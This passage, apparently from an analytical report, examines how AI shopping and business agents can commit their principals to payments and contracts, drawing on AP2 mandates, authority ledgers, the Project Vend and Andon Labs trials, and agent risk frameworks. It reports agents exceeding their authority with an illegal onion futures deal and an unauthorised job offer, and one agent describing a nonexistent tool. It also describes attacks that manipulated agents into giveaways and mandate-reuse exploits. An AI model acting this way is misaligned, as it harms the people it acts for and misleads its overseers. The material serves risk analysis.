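| Closed Payment Mandate | Payment of a specific amount for that basket | As above if the user is present; otherwise the agent | The credential provider, the payment processor and sometimes the card network |

Suppose the bakery's owner wants a particular mixer for at most $500 and plans to be asleep when the sale starts. Under the procedure in AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*, the purchase would go roughly like this:

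1. The agent repeats the task back to the owner and drafts two open mandates containing the model, the $500 ceiling and an expiry date.
2. The owner reads them on the trusted surface and approves them, perhaps with a fingerprint. The mandates include the agent's public key, so that another agent cannot use them.
3. The agent finds the mixer for $470. The shop signs a record of the item and price, which signals that it will fulfil the order.
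4. The agent prepares two closed mandates and signs them with its own key. Both contain a hash of the shop's record, a short code that would no longer match if anyone altered the record.
5. The credential provider compares the payment with the owner's limits and supplies a payment token. The shop compares the order with the owner's conditions, and its processor checks that the token belongs to this purchase.
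6. The shop and the processor return signed receipts.

An owner who stays awake can skip the open mandates, look at the $470 order and approve the closed mandates directly. A shop that doubts whether an order meets the conditions can also require the owner to come back and confirm it.

The Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), which AP2 is designed to work with, describes the checkout mandate as protecting the business and the payment mandate as protecting funds. The shop's signature protects the buyer, who can use it to prove later what the shop offered and at what price.

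If the owner disputes the purchase, anyone checking it must recompute the hash, verify both mandates and confirm that the receipts match them. According to AP2, the mandates can then serve as evidence of "what the user, and each role saw". AP2 does not specify who should bear the loss.

AP2 also allows some arrangements that weaken the evidence. If the agent's provider signs for the user, the proof of consent depends on trusting a company that may be a party to the dispute. One company may play all five roles, which leaves little separation of duties.

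Other protocols cover other parts of a purchase. *Provable Authority* (Blackburn, Hines and colleagues, 2026) describes the Agentic Commerce Protocol, from OpenAI and Stripe, as a standard for agent checkout, and Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol as a way to authenticate agents to merchants. On that description, Visa's protocol would help a merchant recognise a genuine agent, while AP2 would also give the merchant evidence of what the user had approved.

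### Using one approval twice

Software often repeats a request when it gets no reply, which is harmless for a weather forecast but not for a payment. Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in AP2 at eBay in *Zero-Trust Runtime Verification for Agentic Payment Protocols*. They found that the specification they examined did not require the receiving side to ensure that a mandate worked only once. A valid, unexpired mandate could be used to pay twice for the same purchase, or be redirected to a different merchant or task.

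The proposed remedy is a checkpoint between agents and the payment system. It compares the agent, merchant, task and permitted action with those in the mandate. It also records a one-time number from each mandate and rejects that number if it is used again. Removing either check let some of the attacks through.

In simulations with a mock merchant, the checkpoint stopped every attack, while a baseline that checked only signatures and expiry stopped none. This difference is unsurprising, because the baseline lacked exactly the checks that the attacks were designed to get past. The speed result is more useful. At 10,000 transactions a second, the checkpoint took about 3.8 milliseconds on average, so speed is not a good reason to leave it out.

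Version 0.2 of AP2 added some defences against reuse, including a rule that a shopping agent may not reuse an open mandate unless it has received a rejection for its previous attempt. This rule depends on the agent's compliance, but AP2 also treats the agent as a potential attacker. Two shops that each receive an order under the same open mandate may not know about each other. A shared credential provider could catch the second order, but only if it keeps its own record of the first.

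In *Beyond the Mandate*, Aviv, Gandh and colleagues (2026) examined version 0.2 more broadly. They found no complete public deployment to test, so they built their own. They catalogued 48 threats, rated eight of them high in at least one kind of system, and demonstrated attacks covering all eight.

One demonstration works without a forged signature. A user asks for a camera costing no more than $50. A dishonest merchant's terms suggest that checkout may require a higher spending limit, and a faulty update to the agent's instructions allows the change. The user then approves a mandate for up to $80 with no restriction on who receives the money. The user would have a good complaint against the merchant, but the approval looks valid to the credential provider.

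Aviv and colleagues recommend that ordinary code, separate from the language model, enforce the user's original limit. The approval screen should also show the exact maximum and state when the mandate names no payee. These fixes are sensible, but they work only if the code receives the original limit correctly.

The way the study scores threats also bears on whether assessors need a separate measure of binding power:

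**Severity = 0.97 × (conventional security score + agent score) ÷ 2**

The agent score adds up ten factors, including autonomy, tool use and planning, but none of them is the power to create obligations. Reusing a mandate gets a conventional score of 8.9 and an agent score of 4.0 in a simple system, for an overall severity of 6.3. Feeding an agent misleading information before the user signs gets 8.3 and 6.5, for an overall severity of 7.2. Reuse ranks lower, despite its higher conventional score, because it depends less on the agent's own behaviour.

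Neither the conventional score nor the average shows how much an agent could commit its user to pay. A sceptic can fairly answer that the conventional score already covers the damage to payments, but that score makes up only half of the average.

### An organisation's authority record

A mandate suits one shopper with one task, but a company has many people who may spend its money, and their powers change. Banks and large firms already enforce limits and second approvals internally, but Blackburn and colleagues point out that outsiders generally cannot check the result of these controls. A finance director could present a genuine credential after the company has changed that director's powers.

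Their Authority Protocol starts with a versioned record of who may act for the organisation, in what role, for what purpose, up to what amount and for how long. The record can also require two people to approve a payment. In their example, Jane, the finance director of a fictional company, Acme, may approve vendor payments of up to $100,000, but those above $25,000 need a second approver. She lets a purchasing agent pay approved cloud vendors up to $5,000 at a time and $25,000 a month. The agent may prepare larger payments for people to approve, but their approval does not raise the agent's limits.

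The record of Jane's grant proves that she gave the agent this authority, but she may have withdrawn it since. The system must therefore check the current status before each payment. For a routine payment it can use a saved status record, if the record is fresh enough:

**Age of the status record ≤ the shorter of the limit for that level of risk and the limit in the organisation's policy**

Suppose the bakery's owner withdraws the agent's authority at 2:00. If the last saved record dates from 1:55 and records can be used for up to 15 minutes, the agent can still make payments until 2:10. High-risk payments, such as those to a new payee, require a live check. Evidence about the payee, such as a sanctions check, has its own time limits.

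Apparent authority can outlast the withdrawal by much more than 15 minutes if the supplier has not heard of it.

The protocol also computes a code from the exact details of the payment, including the amount and the payee's account. Approvals apply only to that code. If a fraudster changes the account number after Jane approves a payment, the code no longer matches and the payment needs a new approval.

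A payment that passes every check gets a credential that works once and expires within seconds or minutes. The payment system recomputes the code and uses up the credential before or as it sends the money. If the connection fails partway through, the system must find out whether the payment succeeded before trying again. The agent never gets unrestricted access to the company's bank account.

### Two $600 orders and a $1,000 limit

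Checking the balance before each payment does not prevent overspending when orders arrive together. If two copies of the bakery's agent share a daily limit of $1,000 and each tries to buy $600 of flour at the same moment, both orders can pass the check, for a total of $1,200.

| Step | Balance check only | Check with reservation |
|---|---|---|
| The first order arrives | The system reads a balance of $1,000 and approves $600. | The ledger sets aside $600, leaving $400. |
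| The second order arrives before the first payment goes out | The system still reads $1,000 and approves another $600. | The ledger finds only $400 and refuses. |
| Total paid | $1,200 | $600 |

Two simultaneous $600 orders would each pass a check against the bakery's $1,000 limit, but together they would exceed it. Ten such orders would cost $6,000. The bakery's exposure would then depend more on how many copies of the agent run at once than on the limit in its policy.

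The Authority Protocol prevents this with an atomic reservation, which checks the balance and sets money aside in one indivisible step. Like a broker's pre-trade limits, it acts before any money moves. If the first order falls through, the ledger releases the $600 and the second can be retried. The limit holds only if every payment uses the same ledger. If the agent also holds a card with a separate limit, the bakery's real limit is the sum of the two.

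Blackburn and colleagues illustrate the design with invented payments rather than tests. All five are executives of ChainIT, the company behind the design. They list risks that would remain, for example that approvers could collude or that an authorised person could believe a false invoice.

Wu and colleagues tested a related safeguard in their own small program. In each of 100 trials, the program received 32 simultaneous requests to use the same single-use permission and accepted exactly one. This shows that software can enforce single use when requests arrive together. However, the test kept its records in one program's memory, while real payments pass through several companies' systems. Wu and colleagues do not claim the result shows that the program is ready for production.

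### Alice, Bob and the documents they cannot read

All of these checks need limits in a form that software can use, but many companies keep theirs in contracts and policy documents. *Law at the Speed of AI* illustrates the problem with two imaginary payment agents, Alice, who acts for ACME Bank, and Bob, who acts for the bank's customer Globex. Neither can read the credit agreement between the two companies while making a payment.

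Existing controls can still stop a payment above a fixed amount. But suppose the two companies amended the credit agreement last week to exclude payments to one of Globex's subsidiaries. If nobody updated the software, Bob could request a payment to that subsidiary, Alice could make it, and both actions would pass every technical check. If the companies later disagreed about the payment, neither company would have a record linking it to a particular agent and that agent's authority.

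The paper proposes the Autonomy Under Law Architecture (AULA), which would pair the wording of contracts and policies with clauses that a program can evaluate. Software would allow, refuse or escalate each act before it happened. Both companies would use the same version of their shared contract, so an amendment would apply to Alice and Bob at the same time.

That would fix the outdated copy if someone had translated the amendment correctly. A ban on paying one subsidiary is easy to translate, but a duty to act "reasonably" is hard, and two companies might agree on the word precisely because they could not agree on a rule. *Law at the Speed of AI* lists empirical validation among its open questions, so there is no evidence yet of how often such translations would be wrong or how much they would cost.

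### The usual toner

A user's instruction can be just as hard to translate. In an example from FBT Gibbons, someone tells an agent to reorder the usual printer toner. The toner is out of stock, so the agent buys a substitute from an unfamiliar shop and pays extra for overnight delivery. The purchase is below the spending limit and satisfies the rule on substitutes. The office manager then says nobody authorised a new supplier or the extra charge.

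A valid signature can show that the user approved certain limits and that the purchase was within them, but it cannot settle this argument because it cannot show that "the usual toner" meant any toner within those limits. Wu and colleagues acknowledge the same gap in their design, which checks an action against a structured statement of intent but cannot establish that the statement matches what the person wanted.

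FBT Gibbons lists five kinds of evidence that could decide such a dispute: the user's instruction, the settings in force, the agent's reasons, the merchant's terms and the payment authorisation. AP2 provides the strongest evidence of the final order, its price and the payment, and it also preserves the limits the user approved. But it does not cover how an agent works out the user's task, so the signed documents may not show why the agent thought a new supplier was acceptable.

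Disputes over agents' payments may not fit existing categories. Fraud checks are designed to detect stolen cards and hijacked accounts, but in these disputes the agent, account and shop are all genuine. In the United States, Regulation E protects consumers against unauthorised electronic transfers. FBT Gibbons considers it an open question whether a payment counts as unauthorised when the consumer enabled the agent but never approved the specific purchase. A bank could argue that the agent used valid credentials the consumer had given it.

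This is partly an old problem, since a newly hired office assistant could make the same mistake with the toner. Companies can reduce it by requiring confirmation for substitutes and new shops. FBT Gibbons accepts that such controls would help, and that businesses may settle many of these questions in practice before courts do. But confirmations make an agent less convenient, and one that asks about every cartridge saves little time.

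### Limits the supplier has not seen

A precise limit can still fail to protect the bakery if its supplier does not know about it. AP2 reduces this problem because the merchant receives the relevant conditions with the order. A shop that has seen a $500 limit can hardly argue that it reasonably believed the agent could spend $900. However, AP2 makes the agent withhold conditions that the shop does not need for its checks.

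An internal ledger gives suppliers no warning. It may stop the bakery's agent from paying $900, but if the agent has already accepted the order by email, the mill may still have an enforceable contract. Blackburn and colleagues caution that their records do not guarantee enforceability or settle liability in every jurisdiction.

The two $600 orders raise the same problem. If the agent accepted both by email and asked for the money afterwards, the ledger would block the second payment, but the bakery could still owe the second mill $600. The bakery could prevent the debt too by again telling the mills that only numbered orders count, and by reserving the money before its system issued each number.

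For card purchases, the sceptic is mostly right that permission already covers the power to bind others. The shop normally takes the order and the payment together, so the agent's spending limit is close to the most it can commit the bakery to. An assessor would find most of the exposure by asking for that limit and testing it with several orders at once. If the agent also has a mailbox, the assessor would need to read what the bakery has told its suppliers.

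## Experiments in which AI agents traded for real people

Even after setting every limit and warning every supplier, the bakery's owner may not know what the agent will agree to when someone asks it for a favour. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, and Andon Labs, a start-up that tests AI agents by letting them run businesses, have studied this with real goods and money.

In 2025 Anthropic put a Claude model in charge of a small shop in its San Francisco lunchroom. Anthropic's *Project Vend* covers the first phase, which lasted about a month, and a December 2025 report with the same title covers the second. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a week-long market in which agents traded employees' belongings. Andon Labs then put agents in charge of a shop in San Francisco and a café in Stockholm. The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human* covers the shop, and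 Landymore's *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (2026) covers the café.

| Trial | Model and budget | What the agent could agree to alone | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project Vend, first phase | Claude Sonnet 3.7; opening balance not published | Prices, discounts and restocking, with Andon Labs secretly playing the wholesaler | The shop lost money |
| Project Vend, second phase | Claude Sonnet 4.0, later 4.5; budget not published | Prices, discounts and store credit, but a human checked purchases from suppliers | Loss-making weeks largely disappeared |
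| Project Deal | Claude Opus 4.5 for the deals that counted; $100 for each of 69 people | Any purchase or sale for its user | 186 deals worth just over $4,000 |
| Andon Market, San Francisco | Claude Sonnet 4.6; $100,000 | Stock orders, deals with artists and job offers | No profit by August 2026 |
| Andon Café, Stockholm | Google Gemini; $21,000 | Supplies, wholesale accounts and utilities | $5,700 of sales and over $16,000 spent in the first weeks |

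None of the agents was legally a party to its own deals. Andon Labs rents Andon Market's premises and employs its staff. The Northern Voices' *When Your Boss Is a Bot* points out that the café's website names Vectorview AB as the operating company. In Project Deal the agents acted for individual employees, and Anthropic promised that the exchanges would really happen. Nobody tested whether an employee who refused to hand over a snowboard would have broken an enforceable contract. Anthropic's accounts of Project Vend don't identify the legal seller, so a customer with a complaint would have had to pursue Anthropic or Andon Labs.

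### Discounts and store credit

Employees easily persuaded the first lunchroom agent, nicknamed Claudius, to lower its prices. Anthropic reports that they got discount codes by messaging it on Slack, and that it gave away items ranging from a bag of crisps to a tungsten cube. It offered Anthropic employees 25% off, although they were almost all of its customers. When one of them pointed this out, it announced an end to the discount codes but was offering them again within days. It lost the most money by buying many metal cubes and selling them for less than it had paid.

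For a time, Claudius also told customers to pay into an account it had made up. A customer who did so could have argued, with some justification, that they had followed the shop's instructions and owed nothing more.

Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) describes bigger promises. By then the company had seven vending machines in the offices of AI and related companies, with more than 500 users and $14,000 in total sales. One agent, running on Claude Sonnet 4, declared a "Happy Hour" in which everything cost a dollar, and offered a customer $50 of store credit for $1. Another customer, whom the report calls Ben, asked for a thousand of these credits, or $50,000 of credit for $1,000. The agent then let Ben pay the $1,000 out of the new credit. After $13 of orders, Ben had $48,987 left and had apparently paid nothing.

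The same agent sold someone a Tesla Cybertruck for $1. It eventually calculated that it had promised goods costing about $493,000 in return for $40, asked Andon Labs for guidance and cancelled the orders. The buyer's claim to the Cybertruck would probably have been as weak as Bakke's claim to the one-dollar Tahoe, but an honest customer could have believed that Claudius's ordinary discounts were real.

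### The onion contract

During the second phase, an Anthropic engineer asked Claudius about a contract to buy a large quantity of onions in January at a price fixed now. Claudius had a manager by this time, a second agent called Seymour Cash, and Anthropic reports that neither saw a problem. Cash proposed these terms for 400 pounds of onions:

- The two sides would fix a price of $0.65 a pound, or $260 in all.
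- The engineer would buy the onions from a supplier in January at whatever they then cost.
- If the price had risen, the shop would pay the engineer the difference. If it had fallen, the engineer would pay the shop.

The shop would have been betting on the price of onions without handling any. It would have owed $60 if the price had reached $0.80 a pound, the top of the range one supplier had quoted. At $1.30 it would have owed $260, and the terms set no upper limit.

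Another employee then told the agents about the Onion Futures Act, a 1958 law that, according to Anthropic, bans contracts of this kind. Cash cancelled the plan and apologised for the "initial overreach".

Most payment controls would not have stopped this proposal, because no money was due until January. Courts generally refuse to enforce a contract that a statute forbids, so the agents may have been able to make this deal without having the power to bind anyone to it. A regulator could still have acted against the shop, a risk that a measure of binding power alone would not capture.

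### Job offers and leases

After an employee reported thefts from the fridge, Claudius offered that person a job as its security officer at $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage. A colleague objected that Claudius had no authority to employ anyone, and it backed down. It's hard to see how the offer could have bound Anthropic, since nobody in that office could reasonably have believed that Claudius was allowed to hire.

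Luna, the agent that runs Andon Market, was allowed to hire workers. It advertised on Indeed, interviewed applicants by phone and offered some of them work after one call of five to fifteen minutes. The Next Web reports that Luna sometimes disclosed that it was an AI only when asked. Applicants who got an offer had good reason to rely on it. Fortune (2026) reports that Andon Labs formally employs the workers with guaranteed pay, so Luna's job offers led to obligations for the company.

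Claudius and Luna both ran on Claude models and both offered people work, but only Luna's offers counted, because Andon Labs had decided to honor them. This resembles the two bakeries with identical mailboxes. However, Claudius and Luna are not a clean comparison, because Luna used a newer model and had different tools and instructions.

Luna had less say over dismissals than some headlines suggest. One employee was late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written an attendance policy but lost track of it. Andon Labs then told Luna to search its memory for the rules and assess the employee. Luna recommended dismissal, and people at Andon Labs reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. In its own account, quoted by Pirate Wires (2026), Andon Labs acknowledged that Luna "needed a nudge".

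The same employee had once asked to buy snacks with the company card. According to Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, Luna approved the trip and then withdrew its approval, but the employee bought the snacks anyway. The shop could not have known that Luna had done so. The case is the same as that of Rachael's batteries, with an AI agent in Rachael's place.

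The three-year lease was by far the largest known commitment at Andon Market, and it was signed by Andon Labs, not Luna. Andon Labs also owes the rent, although Good Morning America describes Luna as locked into the lease. The programme puts the rent at around $7,500 a month, which comes to $270,000 over the three years if it stays the same, almost three times Luna's entire budget. Andon Labs signed the café's lease too, according to *Andon Labs deploys AI agent to autonomously run a café in Stockholm*.

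The agents made smaller commitments on their own. The café's agent, Mona, set up contracts for electricity and internet, as Daily Sabah's *Meet Mona* reports, and opened accounts with bread and pastry wholesalers. It also ordered 3,000 rubber gloves for a handful of staff. Andon Market's *On Running a Real Business*, a post written by its agent, Luna, lists orders for tinned seafood and greeting cards, and deals to sell artists' work on consignment, that no human approved beforehand. An agent's description of its own powers calls for some caution, because Andon Labs caught a vending agent running on GPT-5 describing in detail a purchasing tool that did not exist.

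### Equal power, unequal skill

Project Deal is the most careful of these experiments, and it is directly relevant to capability. Claude interviewed each of the 69 volunteers about what they wanted to sell and buy and at what prices. Each volunteer then got an agent with instructions based on the interview. The agents posted offers, haggled and closed deals on Slack without going back to their users for approval, and one bought a snowboard identical to the one its user already owned.

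Anthropic ran the market four times in parallel with the same people and goods. In two runs, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's most advanced model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model, instead. Every agent had the same power to commit its user, so a difference in results between Opus and Haiku users in the mixed runs should come from the model.

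Anthropic estimates that people with Opus completed about two more deals each than people with Haiku. Opus got $2.68 more than Haiku when selling the same item and paid $2.45 less when buying one, in a market where the average price was about $20. One seller's broken folding bike went to the same buyer for $65 when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively made no statistically significant difference.

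The $2.45 estimate compares the same items, so it is a better guide to what a weak buying agent costs than the larger gap between the reported averages. Buyers with Haiku paid sellers with Opus $24.18 on average, against $18.63 when both sides had Opus, but those averages may cover different goods.

Anthropic concludes that people with the weaker model, Haiku, did not notice their disadvantage. They rated the fairness of their deals at 4.06 on a seven-point scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, and people with Opus rated theirs at 4.05. Of the 28 people who had Haiku in one mixed run and Opus in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 preferred their Haiku results. That split could be due to chance, but a sample of 28 could also easily miss a modest ability to tell the difference. The fairness ratings are more convincing evidence that people didn't notice. This isn't surprising,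 because someone who pays $14 for a lamp doesn't know that a better agent would have got it for $12.

Capability therefore affected how good a deal was, but not whether it counted. At about five deals a person, the price gap would cost someone with Haiku roughly $13. The $100 budget limited how much an agent could spend, however badly it bargained. If the gap stayed at about an eighth of the price, which nobody has tested, a weak agent would cost the bakery $3,000 on its $24,000 flour contract. This suggests that an assessor needs to know both how skilled an agent is and how much it can sign for, since the same lack of skill costs more on a larger contract.

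The comparison between models comes from the two mixed runs, where no goods changed hands. People honoured the deals from only one run, in which every agent used Opus. Participants did not know at the time which run was real, so the bargaining was probably much the same, but no one actually lost money because another agent used a better model.

### Which safeguards worked

Between the two phases of Project Vend, Anthropic changed the model, the instructions and the tools. Claudius could now always see what it had paid for an item, and could collect payment before ordering. The new instructions also required it to research costs and delivery times before quoting a price, which Anthropic counts among the most effective changes. The prices and delivery times it quoted went up, but became more realistic.

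Adding a manager, Seymour Cash, helped less. After Cash arrived, discounts fell by about 80% and Claudius gave away half as many items, but Cash tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits, which cost the shop even more per sale. Cash refused over a hundred of Claudius's requests to treat customers leniently and approved about eight times as many. Anthropic suspects that the business improved despite its manager. Both agents ran on the same underlying model and shared its weaknesses, which is the danger of separating duties between two agents that run on one model.

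Human approval has the best record as a safeguard. Pranksters copied the Slack profile of an Andon Labs employee and persuaded an agent to sell MacBooks for $5 each, but no one bought any laptops because a person had to make the final purchase. A human reviewer also stopped an email in which an agent proposed to license algorithms from MIT for a customer who claimed to have a million dollars.

Reviewing the email stopped a message before any outsider could rely on it. The purchase review protected the shop's cash, but only after the agent had made a promise to a customer. Like the bakery's ledger, it would not cancel a more believable promise.

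It's impossible to say how much each safeguard contributed, because Anthropic introduced several at once while also upgrading the model, and its employees were getting tired of asking for discounts. When Wall Street Journal reporters took over the testing, they manipulated the agent into giving away its entire inventory, according to Slashdot's *AI That Bankrupted a Vending Machine is Now Running a Store*. The reporters tested the setups from both phases, so this doesn't show that the later safeguards failed completely, but it does suggest that Anthropic's bored employees were an easy test for the agent.

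### Who bore the losses

These trials are small, and most of the evidence comes from their organisers. Project Deal's volunteers were employees of the company that made the agents. Andon Labs has a commercial interest in publicity, and Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) notes that the company announced in September that it was opening up its platform. The company has also been frank about failure. Its café was still not making a profit in November, when *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reported that the fees for running the model matched or exceeded the takings on many days.

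The lunchroom customers tried much harder than ordinary shoppers to trick the agent, so the trials may exaggerate how often an agent makes absurd promises. But the customers also didn't hold the agent to those promises afterwards. Ben, for example, does not seem to have sued over the $48,987 of store credit. The organisers covered the losses and could cancel deals that went too far, so the trials give almost no information about disputes, which is where the power to bind would matter most.

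Andon Labs' later projects are better evidence here because they involve people who never volunteered. Two doctors who visited Andon Market in June spent about two weeks trying to buy two mugs. Luna was offline when they came, and nobody had authorised the human employee to take payment. The mugs arrived broken. In Stockholm, Mona applied to the police for an outdoor seating permit with a sketch it had invented of a street it had never seen. Random Chaos' *AI-run Stockholm cafe wastes supplier and police time, raising experiment ethics* summarises software developer Simon Willison's objection that such experiments burden outsiders. The objection seems right, and the burdens are easy to overlook because they don't appear in the café's accounts.

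### An experiment that would isolate the power to bind

None of these trials was designed to vary the power to bind while keeping the model fixed. Project Deal was designed to vary the model instead, but it happens to include one matched pair. Two of its runs used the same people, the same goods and only Opus agents, but Anthropic honoured the deals from just one, so identical agents created obligations in one market and none in the other. This clearly passes the first test for a separate axis, but it provides little evidence about harm, because nobody knew which run was real until the end and so no one could act differently because of it.

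A proper test could use Project Deal's market with strangers who spend their own money, and an organiser who does not refund their losses. All the agents would have the same model, the same tools and a $100 budget. Only the rules would differ:

| Rule | What the other side is told | What the user can do after the agent agrees |
|---|---|---|
| Final deals | The agent can commit its user | Nothing; the deal stands |
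| Cancellation | The agent can commit its user, who has a day to cancel | Cancel free of charge |
| Signature | Only the user's signature makes a deal | Sign, or do nothing |
| Private limit | The agent can commit its user | Nothing, even if the agent broke a secret $50 limit |
| Announced limit | The agent can commit its user up to $50 | Refuse any deal above $50 |

Users could back out for free under both the cancellation rule and the signature rule, but a user who forgot to act would be bound under the cancellation rule and free under the signature rule. If both rules led to the same losses and disputes, the sceptic would have good grounds for treating the power to bind as a matter of reversibility. The two $50 limits give the agent the same permission, but the other side knows only about the announced one. If agents nearly always kept to the limit, announcing it would add little, and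 a rating of permissions would be enough. If they often broke it, the private limit should leave users with unwanted bills that the announced limit would prevent.

The organiser should record what each user paid compared with the most they had said they would pay, and what the other side lost on deals that fell through. Running every rule with both a strong and a weak model would show whether better bargaining makes the rules matter less. That makes ten combinations. With Project Deal's 69 volunteers, each would have about seven people, so the study would have to be several times larger.

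## Agent permission frameworks: where binding authority is named and where it is merged

Before deploying an agent, a company is more likely to fill in a form recording what the agent may do and how closely people will watch it than to run a controlled experiment, which is rarely possible. Several organisations published frameworks for this purpose in 2025 and 2026. They all cover autonomy and permitted actions, but they address binding commitments in different places, and some omit them.

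### Authority as access

The World Economic Forum's *AI Agents in Action* (2025), written with the consulting firm Capgemini, rates autonomy and authority separately. Authority "defines the actions an agent is permitted to take", on a scale from read-only access to full administrative control. A robot vacuum cleaner has medium autonomy, because it finds its own way around a mapped home, and low authority, because it can only sense, move and clean. The Forum treats both as design choices, so an owner can raise one without changing the other.

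Treating autonomy separately helps with commitments, because a flour agent that follows a fixed procedure has little autonomy but can still commit the bakery to buying $24,000 of flour. However, the permission scale measures access to systems. An agent with full administrative control over the bakery's computers would rank at the top even if it had no contact with suppliers. An agent that could only exchange emails with a mill would rank much lower, though it might commit the bakery for a year.

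Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) cites the Forum's paper for a similar distinction but changes the label. Version 1.5 of IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) contrasts autonomy with "action-space (or authority, capabilities)", meaning the range of actions, including transactions, that an agent's tools and permissions let it take. This label merges what an agent may do with what it can do. A single heading for both cannot show that the bankrupt broker in the Lego example could still hand over the goods but no longer had the power to sell them.

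The Singapore framework also mentions contracts in its account of risk, which IMDA treats as a combination of likelihood and severity. IMDA lists autonomy among the factors that make errors more likely, and the scope and reversibility of an agent's actions among those that make errors more serious. It explains that changes may be hard to reverse if they "trigger downstream obligations e.g. entering into a contract or sale". This is almost exactly the sceptic's position that a contract matters because it is hard to undo.

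### The playbook's authorisation profile

In May 2026 the World Economic Forum published a second guide with Capgemini, *AI Agents in Action*, a playbook for companies that names the power to bind. Its account of authority includes "representational authority" to act on the organisation's behalf and, "where explicitly granted, decisional authority to make binding commitments". An agent with only representational authority might tell a mill what flour the bakery needs, but it would need decisional authority to accept the mill's price.

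This definition covers only authority the organisation has granted explicitly, so it leaves out implied authority and the apparent authority that made Rachael pay for Sam's batteries.

The playbook's main tool is the Agent Capability and Authorization Profile (ACAP), a written record of what one agent may do in one workflow. A company that uses the same agent in two workflows needs two profiles. This suits the power to bind, which depends on the deployment as much as on the model. The profile has seven sections, and the bakery might fill them in like this:

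| Section | What the bakery might record |
|---|---|
| A. Identity and scope | The agent buys flour and nothing else. The owner is responsible for it. |
| B. Operating context | It uses the stock records and one mailbox, and deals with mills in one country. |
| C. Authority and consequential events | It may order up to $500 of flour alone. It may never sign a lease. |
| D. Controls and enforcement | The ordering software rejects anything above $500. |
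| E. Evaluation evidence and promotion gates | It must pass a set of test orders before release, and more before its limit rises. |
| F. Monitoring, incidents and change log | The bakery keeps every order, mistake and change of settings. |
| G. Sign-offs and re-authorisation | The owner signs, and sets a date for the next review. |

Commitments ought to appear in Section C, which contains an authority profile listing permissions for reading, writing, external communications, data exports, financial actions, identity changes and use of resources. The profile has no separate line for binding commitments, although the definition includes them. An assessor could put a purchase under financial actions and an emailed promise under external communications. The onion contract from Project Vend would be harder to place, since no money was due until January.

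The playbook's resource limits don't fill the gap either. They include "spend thresholds", but the playbook introduces these to control the agent's running costs, such as repeated calls to a model. A bakery's agent could stay under a $20 daily cap on those costs and still order a year's supply of rye.

Section C also contains a register of consequential events, which is more promising. The playbook counts an output as consequential if it has a significant impact, including a legal or financial one. For each such output, the company records the action, why it is consequential, whether it is reversible, what checkpoint applies, who approves it and where to escalate problems. The bakery could enter "accepts a supplier's contract", give its legal and financial impact as the reason, and note that the bakery can cancel only if the supplier agrees. So the form has room for a binding commitment,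 but the assessor has to think to include it.

### Twelve scores and twelve classes

Liu, Saxena and Asthana work at the Responsible AI Institute, a membership organisation. Their framework turns the assessment into numbers. In Liu, Saxena and Asthana (2026), in *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)*, an assessor scores an agent from 1 to 3 on twelve dimensions. The Responsible AI Institute's *Why Is Agent Risk Classification So Important?* sorts them into four groups, which cover:

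- **Autonomy and decisions:** human supervision, the scope of the agent's decisions, and whether errors compound over time.
- **Action and reach:** the actions it may take, the systems it can reach, and how many people a failure would affect.
- **Persistence and control:** its memory, the reversibility of its actions, and its control over other agents.
- **Data:** the sensitivity of the data, the harm from combining it, and the ways it can leak out.

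The dimension closest to binding is "action authority". An agent scores 1 if it only reads or advises, 2 if it creates or changes content, and 3 if it has full authority to execute transactions. An agent that emails a promise to a customer is creating content, so it might well score only 2.

The scores then determine a risk tier. A single 3 puts an agent in the high tier, as does the highest level of autonomy, where the user can only watch. The framework also calculates an average, with 1.5 as the threshold for medium risk, but the average never changes the tier because reaching 1.5 requires at least one score of 2 or more, which already rules out the low tier. Using the highest score to set the tier is sensible because it prevents eleven low scores from offsetting one serious danger, but it works only if the assessor notices that danger.

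An example in the same paper shows how easily that can go wrong. Liu and colleagues give a typical commerce agent, which they describe as executing purchases and payments, 1 for action authority, the score for an agent that only reads or advises, and 1 for reversibility. Its total is 15, an average of 1.25, which puts it in the medium tier. Under the rubric's wording, an agent that carries out purchases should score 3 for action authority. Correcting that score would raise the total only to 17 but would move the agent to high risk. Liu and colleagues describe their scores as illustrative and add that extra features could easily raise such an agent's rating. The error still matters because this is the only agent type in the paper whose whole purpose is to make commitments.

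For financial firms, a working draft from September 2026 sorts actions rather than scoring them. It is by Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*. Hsu, a former acting head of the agency that regulates US national banks, is now at MLCommons, a non-profit organisation. The draft describes a deployment D by its scope:

**S(D) = (T, O, A⁺, A⁻, C)**

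T is the autonomy tier, from T0 to T4. O is the setting, including the use, the data and the country. A⁺ and A⁻ are the classes of action the agent may and may not take, and C is the set of controls around it. There are twelve classes of action:

| Class | Action | How hard it is to undo |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Read records | Nothing to undo |
| A2 | Analyse or calculate | Nothing to undo |
| A3 | Draft something for a person | Fully reversible |
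| A4 | Recommend a decision | Fully reversible |
| A5 | Write internal notes or tickets | Reversible |
| A6 | Commit an internal change, such as closing a case | Semi-reversible |
| A7 | Communicate with outsiders | Hard to reverse |
| A8 | Make a limited transaction, such as a trade that can still be cancelled | Partially reversible |
| A9 | Move funds | Irreversible |
| A10 | File a report with a regulator | Irreversible, with legal effect |
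| A11 | Change access rights or infrastructure | Irreversible, and increases other risks |
| A12 | Create other agents or delegate to them | Amplifies other risks |

Hsu and colleagues make a good case for looking at an agent's actions separately from its autonomy. They argue that, judged by actions alone, an agent that reads records without supervision is less risky than an assistant that drafts a wire transfer for someone to approve with one click.

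Only A10 includes the words "with legal effect", but an email that accepts a loan offer also has legal effect, and so does a completed trade. No class covers accepting a contract, even though the draft lists procurement among 52 uses for agents in finance. The sceptic could easily add a thirteenth class, which would help with actions that are always binding, such as clicking "buy". It would help less with email, as the two bakeries' identical messages showed.

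### What users have to confirm

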